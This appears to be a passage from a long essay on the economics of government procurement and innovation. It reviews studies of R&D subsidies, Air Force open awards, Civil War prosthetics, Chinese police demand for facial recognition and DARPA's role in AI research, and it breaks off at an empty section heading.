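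The instrument is the number of a state's senators on the Appropriations Committee, which allocates federal money. Senators on the committee like to bring visible construction projects to their states, which changes the technological mix of purchases there. Seats open through deaths, retirements and changes of majority, which have little to do with local research. I am less confident in the 21-cent estimate than in the direction of the effect, because a company can move research from one state to another without doing more of it.

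### Higher pay instead of more research

These figures measure spending, and a research budget can grow because a firm hires more scientists or because it pays the same scientists more. Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that some public R&D money goes to higher pay for scientists rather than to more research. Specialized engineers take years to train, so when a government suddenly wants more of them, employers bid against each other for those already trained.

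If a firm spends its whole research budget on salaries, and the budget grows by 5 percent while pay rises by 3 percent, the firm gets only about 2 percent more research. Other employers have to match the higher pay, so they may end up doing less research even if they never deal with the government. Moretti and colleagues accept that R&D spending can rise by more than R&D activity. Their 5 to 6 percent is therefore better read as a finding about R&D budgets than about the discoveries they produce.

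### The promise of later orders

Federal agencies often reward a firm that does well on a research contract with a production contract that no rival can bid for, so the research contract can be worth much more than its price. Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, matched $4.2 trillion of federal contracts to publicly traded American companies. They found that companies with government R&D contracts put more of their own money into scientific research, to improve their chances of getting the production work.

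*Buyers of First Resort* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, measured research by scientific publications and more applied work by patents, for 4,520 companies between 1980 and 2015. It relied on changes in funding that individual companies did not control, such as windfalls that agencies received from Congress and the shift in federal priorities after the Cold War.

The effect has weakened over time, which Belenzon and Cioaca link to the government increasingly awarding research and production contracts separately. A company has less reason to add its own money to the research if another company might win the production contract.

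The reward also seems not to reach small laboratories that have no factory. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government*, found that the private returns to government R&D contracts depend on later production contracts only when the award is noncompetitive and the winner is large or vertically integrated (able to make the product as well as design it).

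### Specified and open awards

*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of competition that the US Air Force ran under a federal program that funds research by small businesses. "Conventional" competitions specified the technology, for example a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018, the Air Force ran "open" competitions alongside these, letting firms propose anything they thought it might need.

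Stronger firms are more likely to win awards, so Howell and colleagues isolated the effect of winning with a regression discontinuity, a method for cases where a cutoff decides who gets something. Three officials scored each proposal independently, and the available budget determined how many could win. If there was money for 40 awards, the firms ranked 40th and 41st were almost equally good, but only one got an award. The method estimates how outcomes vary with rank on each side of the cutoff and treats any jump at the cutoff as the effect of winning.

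In simplified form, they estimated

later outcome = β₁ × won + β₂ × won × open + adjustments for rank, score and competition

The effect of winning a specified award is β₁, and the effect of winning an open one is β₁ + β₂. For the chance of a later military contract outside the small-business program, β₁ was −8.6 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and β₂ was 20.0 points. Winning an open award therefore raised that chance by 11.4 points, compared with a sample average of about 16.5 percent.

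Open awards also raised the chance of a later patent by 8.9 points. Winning an open competition raised the chance of later venture funding by about 12 points more than winning a specified one, which had no effect. Specified awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but they did raise the chance of winning further awards from the same small-business program by roughly three times the average rate, an estimate that is only weakly significant. Open awards were about $50,000 each, a third of the size of specified awards.

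It is hard to attribute the whole difference between open and specified competitions to who applied. The open competitions may have attracted better firms, since their applicants were more likely to have already raised venture capital (9.7 percent against 2.3 percent). But among 507 firms that had previously applied to a specified competition, winning an open award still raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points. Howell and colleagues also measured how much the proposals in each specified competition differed from one another. Winners of the looser competitions, where proposals varied more, went on to patent more, while winning one of the narrowest reduced patenting.

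The exact effect sizes are less certain. The confidence interval around the 11.4 points is wide, and the main sample covers 2,283 firms, half of them with about five employees or fewer. A later contract counts as a success even if it is for a different technology from the one in the original award.

Howell and colleagues suggest that the $50,000 award has a large effect because winners use it to find a military customer and then show investors that large orders may follow. Anduril, a venture-backed defense start-up, got its first US government contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in contracts by the end of 2023. Nobody knows how Anduril would have done without the award, but the example shows that a buyer may need to spend very little at the start.

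Weaker evidence from Germany suggests that specifications favor familiar products. In *Public Procurement, the Nature of Innovation, and Growth*, Arrieta Vidal and Zavala (2026) compared the same firms over time as public buyers awarded more or fewer contracts in their industry. Firms in industries more exposed to public procurement introduced fewer products that were new to the market and earned more of their revenue from existing ones. The pattern appeared for supplies and services but not for construction. They suggest that certification rules and compatibility standards make a known product the safer bid. For example, a software buyer may require compatibility with its old systems, which puts new architectures at a disadvantage.

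The effect is small. A typical difference in exposure (one standard deviation) lowers the share of firms with a product new to the market by about 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 16.2 percent. Going from no contracts in an industry to about 11,000 a year would lower it by only 2 points. That can't explain much of the decline that prompted the study, in which the share fell from about 26 percent in the early 2000s to 8 percent in 2023. The estimate is also weakly significant, and the data don't identify which of the surveyed firms won contracts. The finding is consistent with the Air Force results but would not be convincing without them.

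### Artificial limbs in two wars

Patent counts and research budgets show little about what inventors were trying to achieve. *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation* (Clemens and Rogers, 2023) measures this by comparing artificial limbs from the US Civil War and World War I. Both wars created a sudden need for limbs, but governments bought them under very different rules.

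During the Civil War, a board of physicians certified artificial limbs for the Union army, and each soldier chose a maker from the approved list. The government paid a fixed $75 for a leg and $50 for an arm, and with few exceptions makers could not charge the soldier extra. These prices were low. One leading maker told the government that a leg cost him $150 to produce.

By World War I, the choice had largely passed to military doctors and officials, who worried that disabled veterans would not go back to work. American soldiers had to wear standard-issue limbs for months before discharge. Comfort was not a priority, and doctors recommended toughening the stump by pounding it on a hard surface. The exact contract terms are unknown, but the most common type of government contract at the time covered the maker's costs plus a profit, which gives the maker little reason to economize.

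Clemens and Rogers read about 1,200 patents and recorded which qualities each one emphasized. They then trained a machine-learning model to do the same for about 750,000 patents, 814 of them for prosthetic devices. Compared with other medical and mechanical patents, prosthetic patents more than tripled during the Civil War and doubled during World War I.

Inventors also changed which qualities they emphasized. The table shows how much the share of prosthetic patents stressing each quality changed, in percentage points, from before each war to the wartime period.

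| Quality | US, Civil War | US, World War I | Britain, World War I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | +15.2 | +7.9 | +2.8 |
| Simple construction | +23.8 | +4.3 | +22.6 |
| Adjustability | +17.1 | +9.9 | +11.8 |
| Comfort | +15.0 | −11.9 | −23.0 |
| Attachments for work | +4.9 | +6.5 | +11.2 |

The most striking difference is in comfort, which inventors paid more attention to when the wearer chose the artificial limb than when officials did. During World War I, inventors focused instead on attachments for jobs such as welding and woodworking, which officials who wanted veterans back at work would have ordered. The increase in work attachments among American patents is of borderline statistical significance, but the British patents also suggest an increase.

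The evidence that low prices led inventors to focus on cost is good for the Civil War but less clear when the two wars are compared. Prices paid in the Civil War covered a smaller share of the cost of an artificial arm than of a leg, and arm patents shifted further toward cheap production, as one would expect if low prices were responsible. But British inventors in World War I emphasized simple construction almost as much as American inventors had in the Civil War. This may be partly because Clemens and Rogers coded the British patents with a cruder keyword search. With only two wars to compare, other differences between the periods could also have contributed.

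Neither boom lasted. American prosthetic patents fell from 87 in the five years around 1865 to 27 in the five years around 1869. When the government offered Union veterans a replacement limb or cash, most took the cash, so demand fell sharply. The large temporary order clearly redirected inventors, but it did not give prosthetics the lasting head start that the Navy gave light-water reactors.

Low prices don't always lead to cheaper designs. Ji and Rogers (2024), in *The Long-Run Impacts of Regulated Price Cuts*, studied medical devices bought through Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people. Price cuts, which reached 61 percent over ten years for some devices, reduced new products by 25 percent and patent filings by 75 percent. Manufacturers also outsourced more production abroad, which was associated with more product defects. The outcome may have differed from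 the Civil War because wartime orders grew enormously while prices were low, so makers could still profit from volume. Medicare cut manufacturers' margins without a comparable increase in orders.

### What transfers to AI

The elasticity of 0.52 from Moretti and colleagues does not apply to a frontier developer. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion of its own money on research and receives $10 million in government R&D funds. If the government doubled its contribution, the elasticity would imply about $4.3 billion of extra private research, which is absurd. The estimate comes from industries where public money often pays for a substantial part of research. The aerospace figure of 64 cents per dollar would imply $6.4 million, which is more believable but negligible in the developer's budget.

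What the government pays for also matters. A contract to develop a new capability resembles the R&D funding in these studies, while a subscription to an existing model is an ordinary purchase. Slavtchev and Wiederhold's results give some reason to expect high-tech purchases to encourage research, but their estimate covers whole state economies, so it can't be used to predict what one supplier will do.

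The idea that a small buyer can have a large influence applies better to AI. Air Force awards of $50,000 affected what firms did next, apparently because the firms and their investors were thinking about later orders. The effect should be strongest for young AI companies that want to sell to the military. A frontier developer with millions of paying users doesn't need a small award to prove its technology useful. It may still invest in the hope of a much larger contract, as the companies in Belenzon and Cioaca's data did.

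The contrast between open and specified awards is harder to apply. An agency that buys a general-purpose model and lets its staff find uses for it is closer to the open approach. The German results suggest that an agency that demands compatibility with old software and a long list of certifications will tend to get familiar products. But an "any lawful use" clause specifies what the buyer may do with a model, not how the developer should build it, and none of these economists studied such a clause.

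Goolsbee's finding probably applies more strongly to AI than to most fields, at least in the short run, because few people have experience training the largest models. New government money could draw people away from safety research, as in the worked example with a fixed headcount. Moretti and colleagues note that this depends on how easily researchers can move between industries and countries. AI developers can recruit from physics, mathematics and software, so the shortage should ease as newcomers learn the field.

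None of these studies measures safety work. The defect rates in Ji and Rogers come closest, but they measure the reliability of finished devices, not research on making them safer. Clemens and Rogers's method could help measure safety work at AI developers. Researchers could code developers' papers, patents and model documentation for attention to oversight, reliability, misuse and security, then compare the years before and after a major government contract. This approach would miss whatever the developer kept secret, which could include most of its classified work.

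## Statistical studies of AI firms and researchers with state backing

Economists have studied China's facial recognition market, where the government is the dominant buyer, in unusual detail. Police departments there pay software firms to find faces in street-camera footage, which gives the firms access to footage that nobody else can obtain. A firm could reuse that footage, or an algorithm trained on it, in products for shops and offices. But police work also takes up engineers' time, so a contract could instead reduce a firm's commercial output. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) measured which effect was larger in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*.

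### Matching firms, contracts and products

Researchers used company databases to identify 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition software, including specialists such as Yitu and the AI units of conglomerates such as Baidu. They then searched about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for these firms and found 28,023 matches. Of these firms, 1,095 had won at least one contract, and most had won their first from a public security agency, such as a police department or border control. In August 2018, for example, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyze at least 30 million facial images.

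Chinese firms must register new software and major upgrades with a ministry, and Beraja and colleagues used these registrations to count each firm's products. They sorted the products by customer, labeling 13,000 descriptions by hand and training a neural network to label the rest. A "visual recognition system for smart retail" counted as commercial, and a system for monitoring traffic on main roads counted as government software. Products with no clear customer went into a third category.

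The network identified the right customer only 72 percent of the time, so the commercial count probably includes some police software. Restricting the sample to products that the network classified with high confidence barely changed the results. This eases the concern somewhat, although a network can also misclassify products with high confidence.

The contracts don't record how much footage a firm received, so Beraja and colleagues used a proxy, the number of high-resolution cameras per resident that governments in the same prefecture (an administrative area, usually a city and its surroundings) had bought by the contract date. A dense network of cameras films the same face many times, which makes the footage better for training. They called a contract "data-rich" if its prefecture was above the median on this measure and "data-scarce" if it was below.

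### The triple-difference design

A before-and-after comparison would credit the contract with any growth that was coming anyway. Comparing firms that have won a contract with firms that have not yet won one removes growth common to the whole industry, but a contract also brings money, reputation and political connections. The third comparison, between data-rich and data-scarce police contracts, is meant to isolate the data. In simplified form, the equation for a firm's cumulative number of products is

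products = β₁ × after × data-rich + β₂ × after + firm effect + period effect

The firm effect controls for permanent differences between firms, and the period effect controls for changes that affect all firms at once, such as a new national AI policy. β₂ is the change after a data-scarce contract, and β₁ is the extra change after a data-rich one. The full version estimates β₁ and β₂ separately for each half-year before and after a firm's first contract. The estimates for three years after the first contract were as follows.

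| Change in products three years after first police contract | Commercial | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Data-scarce contract | +5.8 | +5.6 |
| Data-rich contract | +7.7 | +8.5 |
| Difference (β₁) | +1.9 | +2.9 |

Only the last row estimates the effect of the data. That effect is a 20 percent increase in commercial products over the pre-contract level and a 52 percent increase in government products. Serving the police therefore led the firms to produce more commercial products, but it also shifted their overall output toward the police. The commercial estimate is fairly imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.8 to 2.9 products.

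Firms that won data-rich contracts were older than the comparison firms and had already registered more software, an average of 27 products against 21. Growth did not differ significantly between the two groups in the two years before the contract, which matters because faster earlier growth would have weakened the comparison. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues excluded Beijing and Shanghai, or contracts in a firm's home province, where political connections might matter most. It held too for subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract, and which therefore had less reputation to gain.

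The result also held after controlling for the contract's monetary value, the prefecture's wealth and the contract's wording. This matters for small buyers because it suggests that two police departments paying similar amounts can affect a supplier differently if one has more footage to share. Firms apparently knew this, since more of them bid for data-rich contracts and they bid lower prices. It remains possible that prefectures with many cameras are also more demanding customers in ways that nobody measured.

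Working with large datasets could also have taught firms skills that helped their commercial products. Winners of data-rich contracts released more software for storing and managing data. But the estimates hardly changed when Beraja and colleagues controlled for each firm's previous output of this software, so they attribute much of the commercial gain to direct reuse of the data or the trained algorithms.

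### From firms to the whole economy

If a firm releases more products by hiring away its rivals' engineers, the country as a whole gains little. The published article studies only the effects on firms. In a working-paper version with the same title, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2020) addressed the whole economy by adding data to Acemoglu's model of directed technical change.

Firms in their model can develop government software, commercial software, or products that need no data. The state uses government software for surveillance, which generates government data as a by-product. Ordinary business generates private data in the same way. Firms can buy private data on the market, but they get government data only by winning a contract. The data available for a commercial product combine both kinds:

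effective data = (α × G^((γ−1)/γ) + (1−α) × P^((γ−1)/γ))^(γ/(γ−1))

G is government data, P is private data, α is how useful government data is in commercial products, and γ is how easily one kind of data can replace the other. A high α means strong economies of scope.

Beraja and colleagues prove that giving contractors more government data raises the economy's long-run growth rate. Contractors earn more, which raises the return on investment and draws money into research. Commercial software also becomes cheaper relative to other products. Whether research shifts toward software then depends on how readily buyers switch to it. A sufficient condition for the shift is

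ε ≥ (χ + β(χ−1)) / (1 + β(χ−1))

where ε is the elasticity of substitution between software and other products, χ is the elasticity between different products of the same kind, and β is the weight of data in making software. If χ is 3 and β is 0.5, for example, ε has to be at least 2.

Faster growth can leave people worse off, because research and surveillance use resources that people could otherwise consume. If people discount the future at 4 percent a year and have logarithmic utility, permanently raising growth from 2.0 to 2.1 percent is worth about 2.5 percent of their consumption. If the extra research and surveillance cost more than that, the policy does net harm. In the calibrated model, providing government data is never worthwhile when α is below 0.7. Beraja and colleagues put α at 0.82, because commercial output responded about two-thirds as strongly as government output. The published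 estimates give roughly the same ratio in numbers of products, but only about two-fifths in percentage terms, which might justify a lower α.

People may also dislike being watched, and a state that values surveillance for its own sake will buy more of it than its citizens want, even if many commercial products result. In a later draft, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) concluded that a surveillance state's demand for AI may incidentally promote growth while distorting innovation and infringing civil liberties.

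The model is useful for showing how these effects interact, but its numbers shouldn't be taken as forecasts. In one exercise, cutting surveillance spending by 40 percent, roughly the gap between China and the United States, lowers annual growth from 6 percent to 4.7 percent. That exercise starts with the state spending a third of total output on surveillance software, whereas China spent about 1.3 percent of GDP on domestic security of all kinds in 2018.

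### Unrest and police purchases

Police departments might buy more facial recognition in cities where the AI industry is already booming, so Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, looked for a cause of police demand unrelated to the industry and used local political unrest. A prefecture with one standard deviation more unrest bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition AI in the next quarter, and its police also bought more cameras.

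Unrest may be more common in fast-growing places, so they also predicted it from the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a local protest happens too. Unrest predicted this way had an even larger effect on police purchases, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. The purchases seem to have helped police limit unrest. Where police had one standard deviation more AI, the effect of protest-favoring weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller, though the baseline estimate is only weakly significant.

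Firms that won a police contract just after a period of high unrest released about ten more products over the next two years, an increase of 49 percent, and about five of these were commercial. To separate the effect of police demand from the general benefits of a government contract, Beraja and colleagues compared these firms with others that won contracts from agencies such as schools or banks in places with equally high unrest. The table shows how many more products the police suppliers released.

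| Measure of unrest | Allowing for firm size and contract value? | All products | Commercial products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | No | +9.8 | +5.5 |
| Observed | Yes | +4.0 (not significant) | +2.0 (not significant) |
| Predicted from weather | No | +7.5 | +3.2 |
| Predicted from weather | Yes | +4.1 | +1.6 |

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Controlling for firm size and contract value cuts the estimates by roughly half, so money may explain part of the gain, unlike in the comparison of data-rich and data-scarce contracts. Beraja and colleagues object that this adjustment goes too far, because a valuable contract is one way police demand helps a supplier. The adjustment also combines firm size and contract value in one index, so it can't show which of them matters.

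They also checked whether the suppliers' gains came at other firms' expense. Firms without government contracts didn't release fewer products when they were based in places with unrest, were based near a police supplier, or shared a parent company with one. If anything, they released more. This is evidence against crowding out, though the comparison could miss nationwide competition for engineers, which would affect nearby and distant firms alike.

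### Selling the same product abroad

Suppliers also became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning one of these police contracts. A buyer can therefore influence what is available to customers it has never dealt with. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) traces where such products went, using data collected on 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. China had the most deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

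For each pair of countries, one study compared the chance of a surveillance AI deal with the chance of trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. Relative to those technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to export surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports did not show this difference. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years when they had more domestic unrest, the same pattern as in Chinese prefectures.

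The data on deals come largely from company announcements and news reports, and American firms might not publicize sales to autocrats. However, excluding American exports from the comparison between China and the rest of the world gave similar results. Beraja and colleagues note that Chinese AI firms also receive generous subsidies and benefit from programs to train and recruit talent. The trade figures cannot separate these influences from the effect of having the police as customers, so the change in individual suppliers after a police contract is better evidence that the buyer mattered.

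### Public money and American AI patents

Governments may have had more influence on AI before it had many commercial buyers. In *The direction of technical change in AI and the trajectory effects*, Iori, Martinelli and Mina (2021) examined 114,670 AI-related US patents granted between 1976 and 2019. Government bodies owned 929 of them, and 3,597 acknowledged government funding, so at most about 4 percent had direct government backing. The Navy, Army and Air Force together held more than 60 percent of the government-owned patents.

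Economists usually measure a patent's importance by how many later patents cite it. This can miss an invention that had few direct successors but started a line of work. A patent cited by only two others, each of which led to fifty more inventions, may have shaped the field more than a patent cited by ten that led to none. Iori and colleagues therefore measured each patent's influence along all the chains of later patents that built on it.

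By this measure, government-backed patents had a large influence on the development of AI, and patents filed by government agencies themselves had the most influence. The influence was greatest in the early years and weakened as private incentives took over. Agencies may simply have funded the areas with the most promise. Iori and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching government-backed patents with similar private ones and by using an instrumental variable, and their general results held.

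"Direction" here means which earlier inventions the field built on, whereas in Acemoglu's theory it means whether new technology favors one factor of production, such as skilled labor, over another. Much of the money paid for research at universities, companies and the agencies' own laboratories, so the government was more a funder than a customer. The study is good evidence that a small amount of early public money can have lasting effects on AI, but weaker evidence that a large order placed today would redirect a mature developer. Patents are also a poor record of recent AI research, since developers publish many advances as papers or keep them secret.

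### How far this carries to large language models

The Chinese results depend on the police having data that firms could not get elsewhere. Large language models are different because developers train them mostly on text and code from the web, books and other non-government sources. Beraja and colleagues recognize that government data may have no effect on commercial products when private data are a good enough substitute.

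In the formula for effective data, the benefit of government data depends heavily on how easily private data can substitute for it. Suppose a developer receives government data equal to 1 percent of the private data it already has, and both kinds are equally useful (α = 0.5). Effective data rise by 1 percent if the two are perfect substitutes, but by 21 percent if they are imperfect substitutes with γ equal to 2. A small dataset can therefore be valuable if it covers something the developer's other data do not. More government reports and public records would probably add little to a general-purpose model, while labeled satellite images or medical histories might add a lot to a specialized one. Beraja and colleagues mention health and geospatial data as likely cases, and cite a contract under which Amazon would need access to non-public data from Britain's National Health Service.

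The developer must also be allowed to reuse what it gets. It does not need to keep the data, because an algorithm trained on them can improve its other products. But if the buyer keeps both the data and the trained model on a classified network, the commercial version gains only from the engineers' experience. A defense department could therefore offer US developers unique data under contract without affecting their public models.

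The size of a contract relative to the firm also matters, as it did for the Air Force's small awards. Before their first police contract, the Chinese firms had registered about 24 software products on average and had around $26 million in capital, so one contract could plausibly change such a firm's plans. The Chinese evidence therefore applies better to smaller companies that build specialized tools than to frontier developers, especially in fields where the government holds most of the data.

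These studies don't measure safety work either. Software registrations and patents would miss most alignment and oversight research, and the economists did not count products for reliability testing or security separately. Many people would regard tracking protesters as misuse, but it is part of what the police were paying for, so a safeguard against it would have made a supplier's product less valuable to its main customer. A count of new products can't show which safeguards firms decided to leave out.

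## DARPA's influence on artificial intelligence research

Government-backed patents influenced AI most in the field's early years, but patents don't show how the funding had its effect. Historians can sometimes work this out, and one well-documented case is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The U.S. government created DARPA after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the agency has paid for AI research since the 1960s. It is small for its reputation, with about 220 government employees, nearly 100 of them program managers, and roughly 250 programs, according to Kris Yotam's wiki.

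### Patron and first customer

A program manager at DARPA chooses a problem, looks for people who might solve it, and decides how long to fund them. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* treats this freedom as one of the two biggest differences between DARPA and larger science funders such as the National Science Foundation. The other is that DARPA has customers, the armed services. Even when the research is basic, someone at the agency asks how the military could use it.

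DARPA's directors have differed in how strictly they required research to have a military use. In the 1960s, the agency's computing office wanted its work to benefit the country, including the military. Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, often refused to fund a project past a certain stage unless one of the military services had set aside its own money to continue it.

Managers also differ in how they allocate funding. Stephen Squires, who ran DARPA's work on computer design in the 1980s, started many ideas on small budgets and gave more money to those that kept working at a larger scale. Jack Schwartz, who headed the computing office from 1987, preferred to fund work that was already advancing and cut work that lagged.

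DARPA rarely uses the technology it funds, unlike Project Maven, which bought AI for military analysts to use. DARPA has to persuade another part of the Pentagon to become the lasting customer, and until then it sometimes fills that role itself by buying the first copies of a machine and giving them to researchers. It did this with massively parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors. By 1993, two companies that DARPA had supported, Thinking Machines and Intel, held about two-thirds of the commercial market for these computers.

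In *Strategic Computing*, their history of DARPA's main AI program of the 1980s, Roland and Shiman (2002) report that critics accused DARPA of favoring two computer makers, Thinking Machines and Intel. Congressional auditors found that DARPA had played no part in any major purchase of a competitor's machine. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy about a year later, and some people believe that DARPA's support had shielded it from the market for too long. Intel had plenty of other business and was not harmed in this way. Its customers also influenced what DARPA funded. DARPA had ordered Intel's Delta machine only to test a new communications system, but researchers liked it so much that a group of them raised money for a bigger one, and DARPA then added $9.3 million.

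### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the Strategic Computing program, which was supposed to produce machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. Robert Kahn, the head of the computing office, wanted to improve chips, computer designs and AI software together and see what uses emerged. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, doubted that Congress would fund such a vague plan, so he insisted on three military applications with target dates.

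| Application | Main intended buyer | What DARPA asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's Associate | Air Force | A "virtual crew member" that revises mission plans and understands spoken commands | Worked in a slow simulation but never reached a standard cockpit |
| Battle Management | Navy | Software that tracks forces and drafts plans for commanders | Helped monitor ships in the Pacific by about 1987 |
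| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Army | A scout vehicle that drives itself more than 30 miles | DARPA dropped it, but work on a related university vehicle continued |

The demand for the capabilities in the table came largely from DARPA, which needed a program it could sell, rather than from the military. The Army saw no pressing need for a robot scout and put no money into its early development. Clinton Kelly, who planned the applications, asked vision researchers what they could achieve and by when, found their answers too cautious, and added about 20 percent. The vehicle needed a computer that could execute at least 10 billion instructions a second, but ordinary machines of the time managed 30 or 40 million.

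The Air Force was keener on its application, the Pilot's Associate, and so were its suppliers. DARPA awarded McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million and Lockheed $13.2 million to develop it. Both companies agreed to cover half the development costs because they thought the work would help them win the contract for a new fighter. Belenzon and Cioaca found the same motive in their data on federal contractors. In a 1988 demonstration, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. Faster computers could fix that, but a harder problem was that the software could not reliably recognize certain maneuvers or predict where they would lead. By 1991 the project had little chance of being finished.

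Battle Management had a more modest aim, and its developers worked much more closely with their customer. They installed their computers at Pearl Harbor, next to the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet, and fed them the same data the headquarters received. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong with it. Some planning tasks that had taken 15 hours came to take 90 minutes. Many of the Carnegie Mellon University researchers working on the part of the system that went on ships had no security clearance, so they used invented data and handed over a new version twice a year to see how it performed on real data. They built a useful product with almost no access to their customer's data, whereas the Chinese police suppliers had benefited from such access.

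Roland and Shiman conclude that the program pursued what the technology made possible. Expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) and computer vision had seemed the most promising parts of AI but turned out to be the greatest disappointments. Roland and Shiman judge that speech and language software met or exceeded the goals of 1983, although in 1990 it still couldn't handle a noisy, stressful setting such as a cockpit. By the late 1980s DARPA had quietly given up on machine intelligence and was pursuing computing speed instead.

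Demanding specific applications seems to have worked much as guaranteeing vaccine markets did in Finkelstein's study. It produced something useful where the necessary knowledge was nearly ready but had little effect where that knowledge was missing. The program's general-purpose work had a more lasting effect. It funded MOSIS, a service that let university researchers get their chip designs manufactured, and helped show that massively parallel computers could do practical work. The program also paid for DART, software for planning military logistics. Some say DART's contribution to the 1991 Gulf War justified everything the program had spent on AI, though Roland and Shiman report this claim without endorsing it.

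### Speech research and the common task method

DARPA cut most of its speech contracts in the mid-1970s, under a director who wanted quicker military results. Teams at the Institute for Defense Analyses, Carnegie Mellon and the research company BBN kept developing statistical methods, including hidden Markov models, which work out the most probable words behind a series of sounds. These methods were central to the speech systems of the 1980s, and DARPA later found them valuable. This isn't a clean test of how the field develops without DARPA's support, because these institutions were still getting DARPA money for other work.

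When DARPA returned to speech research, it brought a new way of judging results, called the common task method. The method was a response to Pierce, an influential critic who had complained that the field was being fooled by attractive theories and paid too little attention to performance.

1. The funder defines a task, such as transcribing read sentences, and gives every team the same recordings to train on.
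2. It keeps other recordings back for the test.
3. Each team runs its system on the test recordings, and everyone's output is scored by the same formula.
4. The teams meet, compare scores and explain what they did.

For speech, the usual formula is

word error rate = (wrong words + missed words + added words) / words actually spoken

If a speaker says 1,000 words and a system gets 40 wrong, misses 10 and adds 10, its error rate is 6 percent. The score doesn't show why the system failed or whether it understood the speaker, but anyone can calculate it and it leaves little room for dispute.

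The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran DARPA's speech recognition tests. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* set out the rules for an early round. Charles Wayne, who managed the speech program from 1988, had a standard library of spoken sounds made for the tests, and the annual meetings became known as "bake-offs". By the fall of 1989, the Sphinx system could recognize a thousand-word vocabulary from new speakers with 94 percent accuracy. Researchers who had resented being tested twice a year were soon testing their own systems every hour, because a shared score let them see at once whether a small change helped.

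The method spread to language research in general. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in the field. The older ones remembered "patient money" from DARPA, which came with no required deliverables, and demonstrations that people judged by whether a machine had ever done such a thing before. One said that under Tether this gave way to metrics that DARPA ran every year. Some regretted the change because ideas that didn't score well at once, including neural networks, lost their funding. Many others welcomed it because they thought scores had brought people together and put an end to elegant methods that didn't work.

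Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmarking changed what AI researchers counted as progress and so prepared the way for a field devoted almost entirely to ever-larger deep learning models. Deep learning does well under this system because its scores rise reliably with more data and computing power. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) relays their point that when only a record score earns a prestigious publication, the safest choice is to improve a proven method slightly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks predicts the same thing. The history slightly complicates this argument, because the scoring system first deprived neural networks of support and later made them dominant. DARPA influenced how methods competed without knowing which would win.

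Sources disagree about how much credit DARPA deserves for the common task method. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) says that the agency had the authority and resources to make it the norm, but that Bill Highleyman had described many of its principles in a 1959 thesis. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) treats Fred Jelinek of IBM, which supplied data, as equally important. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts that David Aha, a graduate student, set up a public collection of datasets for machine learning outside speech at around the same time. Researchers would probably have adopted shared tests in some form without DARPA, but the agency seems to have made them compulsory earlier in speech and language, where many laboratories depended on its money.

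Testing is the best example in DARPA's history of the agency's influence outlasting its spending. A test that everybody wants to do well on affects more people than a research contract does, because it also reaches those who have never had a contract, and it costs very little to keep running.

### The driving challenges, 2004 to 2007

DARPA returned to self-driving vehicles in 2004 with a race that it says was meant to speed up technology that could meet military requirements. It offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest across the desert from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. No vehicle finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, covered a little over 7 of about 140 miles. When DARPA repeated the race in 2005 on a different desert course, five vehicles finished and Stanford University won $2 million. In the 2007 race, vehicles had to obey traffic rules among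 other cars in a mock town, and Carnegie Mellon won.

DARPA's self-driving races gave engineers a reason to build complete vehicles and made it easy for Google to see who was good at it. Google started its self-driving project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and hired Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's. That project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis, and Urmson later co-founded Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks.

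DARPA did not create the self-driving car industry. Carnegie Mellon had been working on self-driving vehicles since the 1980s, partly with money from Strategic Computing, so one of the strongest teams already existed when the prize was announced. In Germany, Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues, working with Daimler-Benz, had built a car that did most of the driving itself on a 1995 trip from Munich to Denmark. A company with Google's money might well have tried to build self-driving cars without any race. But the sequence of events strongly suggests that the races affected when the work started or who did it.

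DARPA's work on self-driving vehicles benefited passengers more than the military. Companies such as Waymo built their cars for paved and carefully mapped streets, where their paying customers are, but an army scout vehicle can't count on having pavement or detailed maps. DARPA had brought the engineers together, but once a commercial market appeared, it influenced them much more than the agency did.

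### The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

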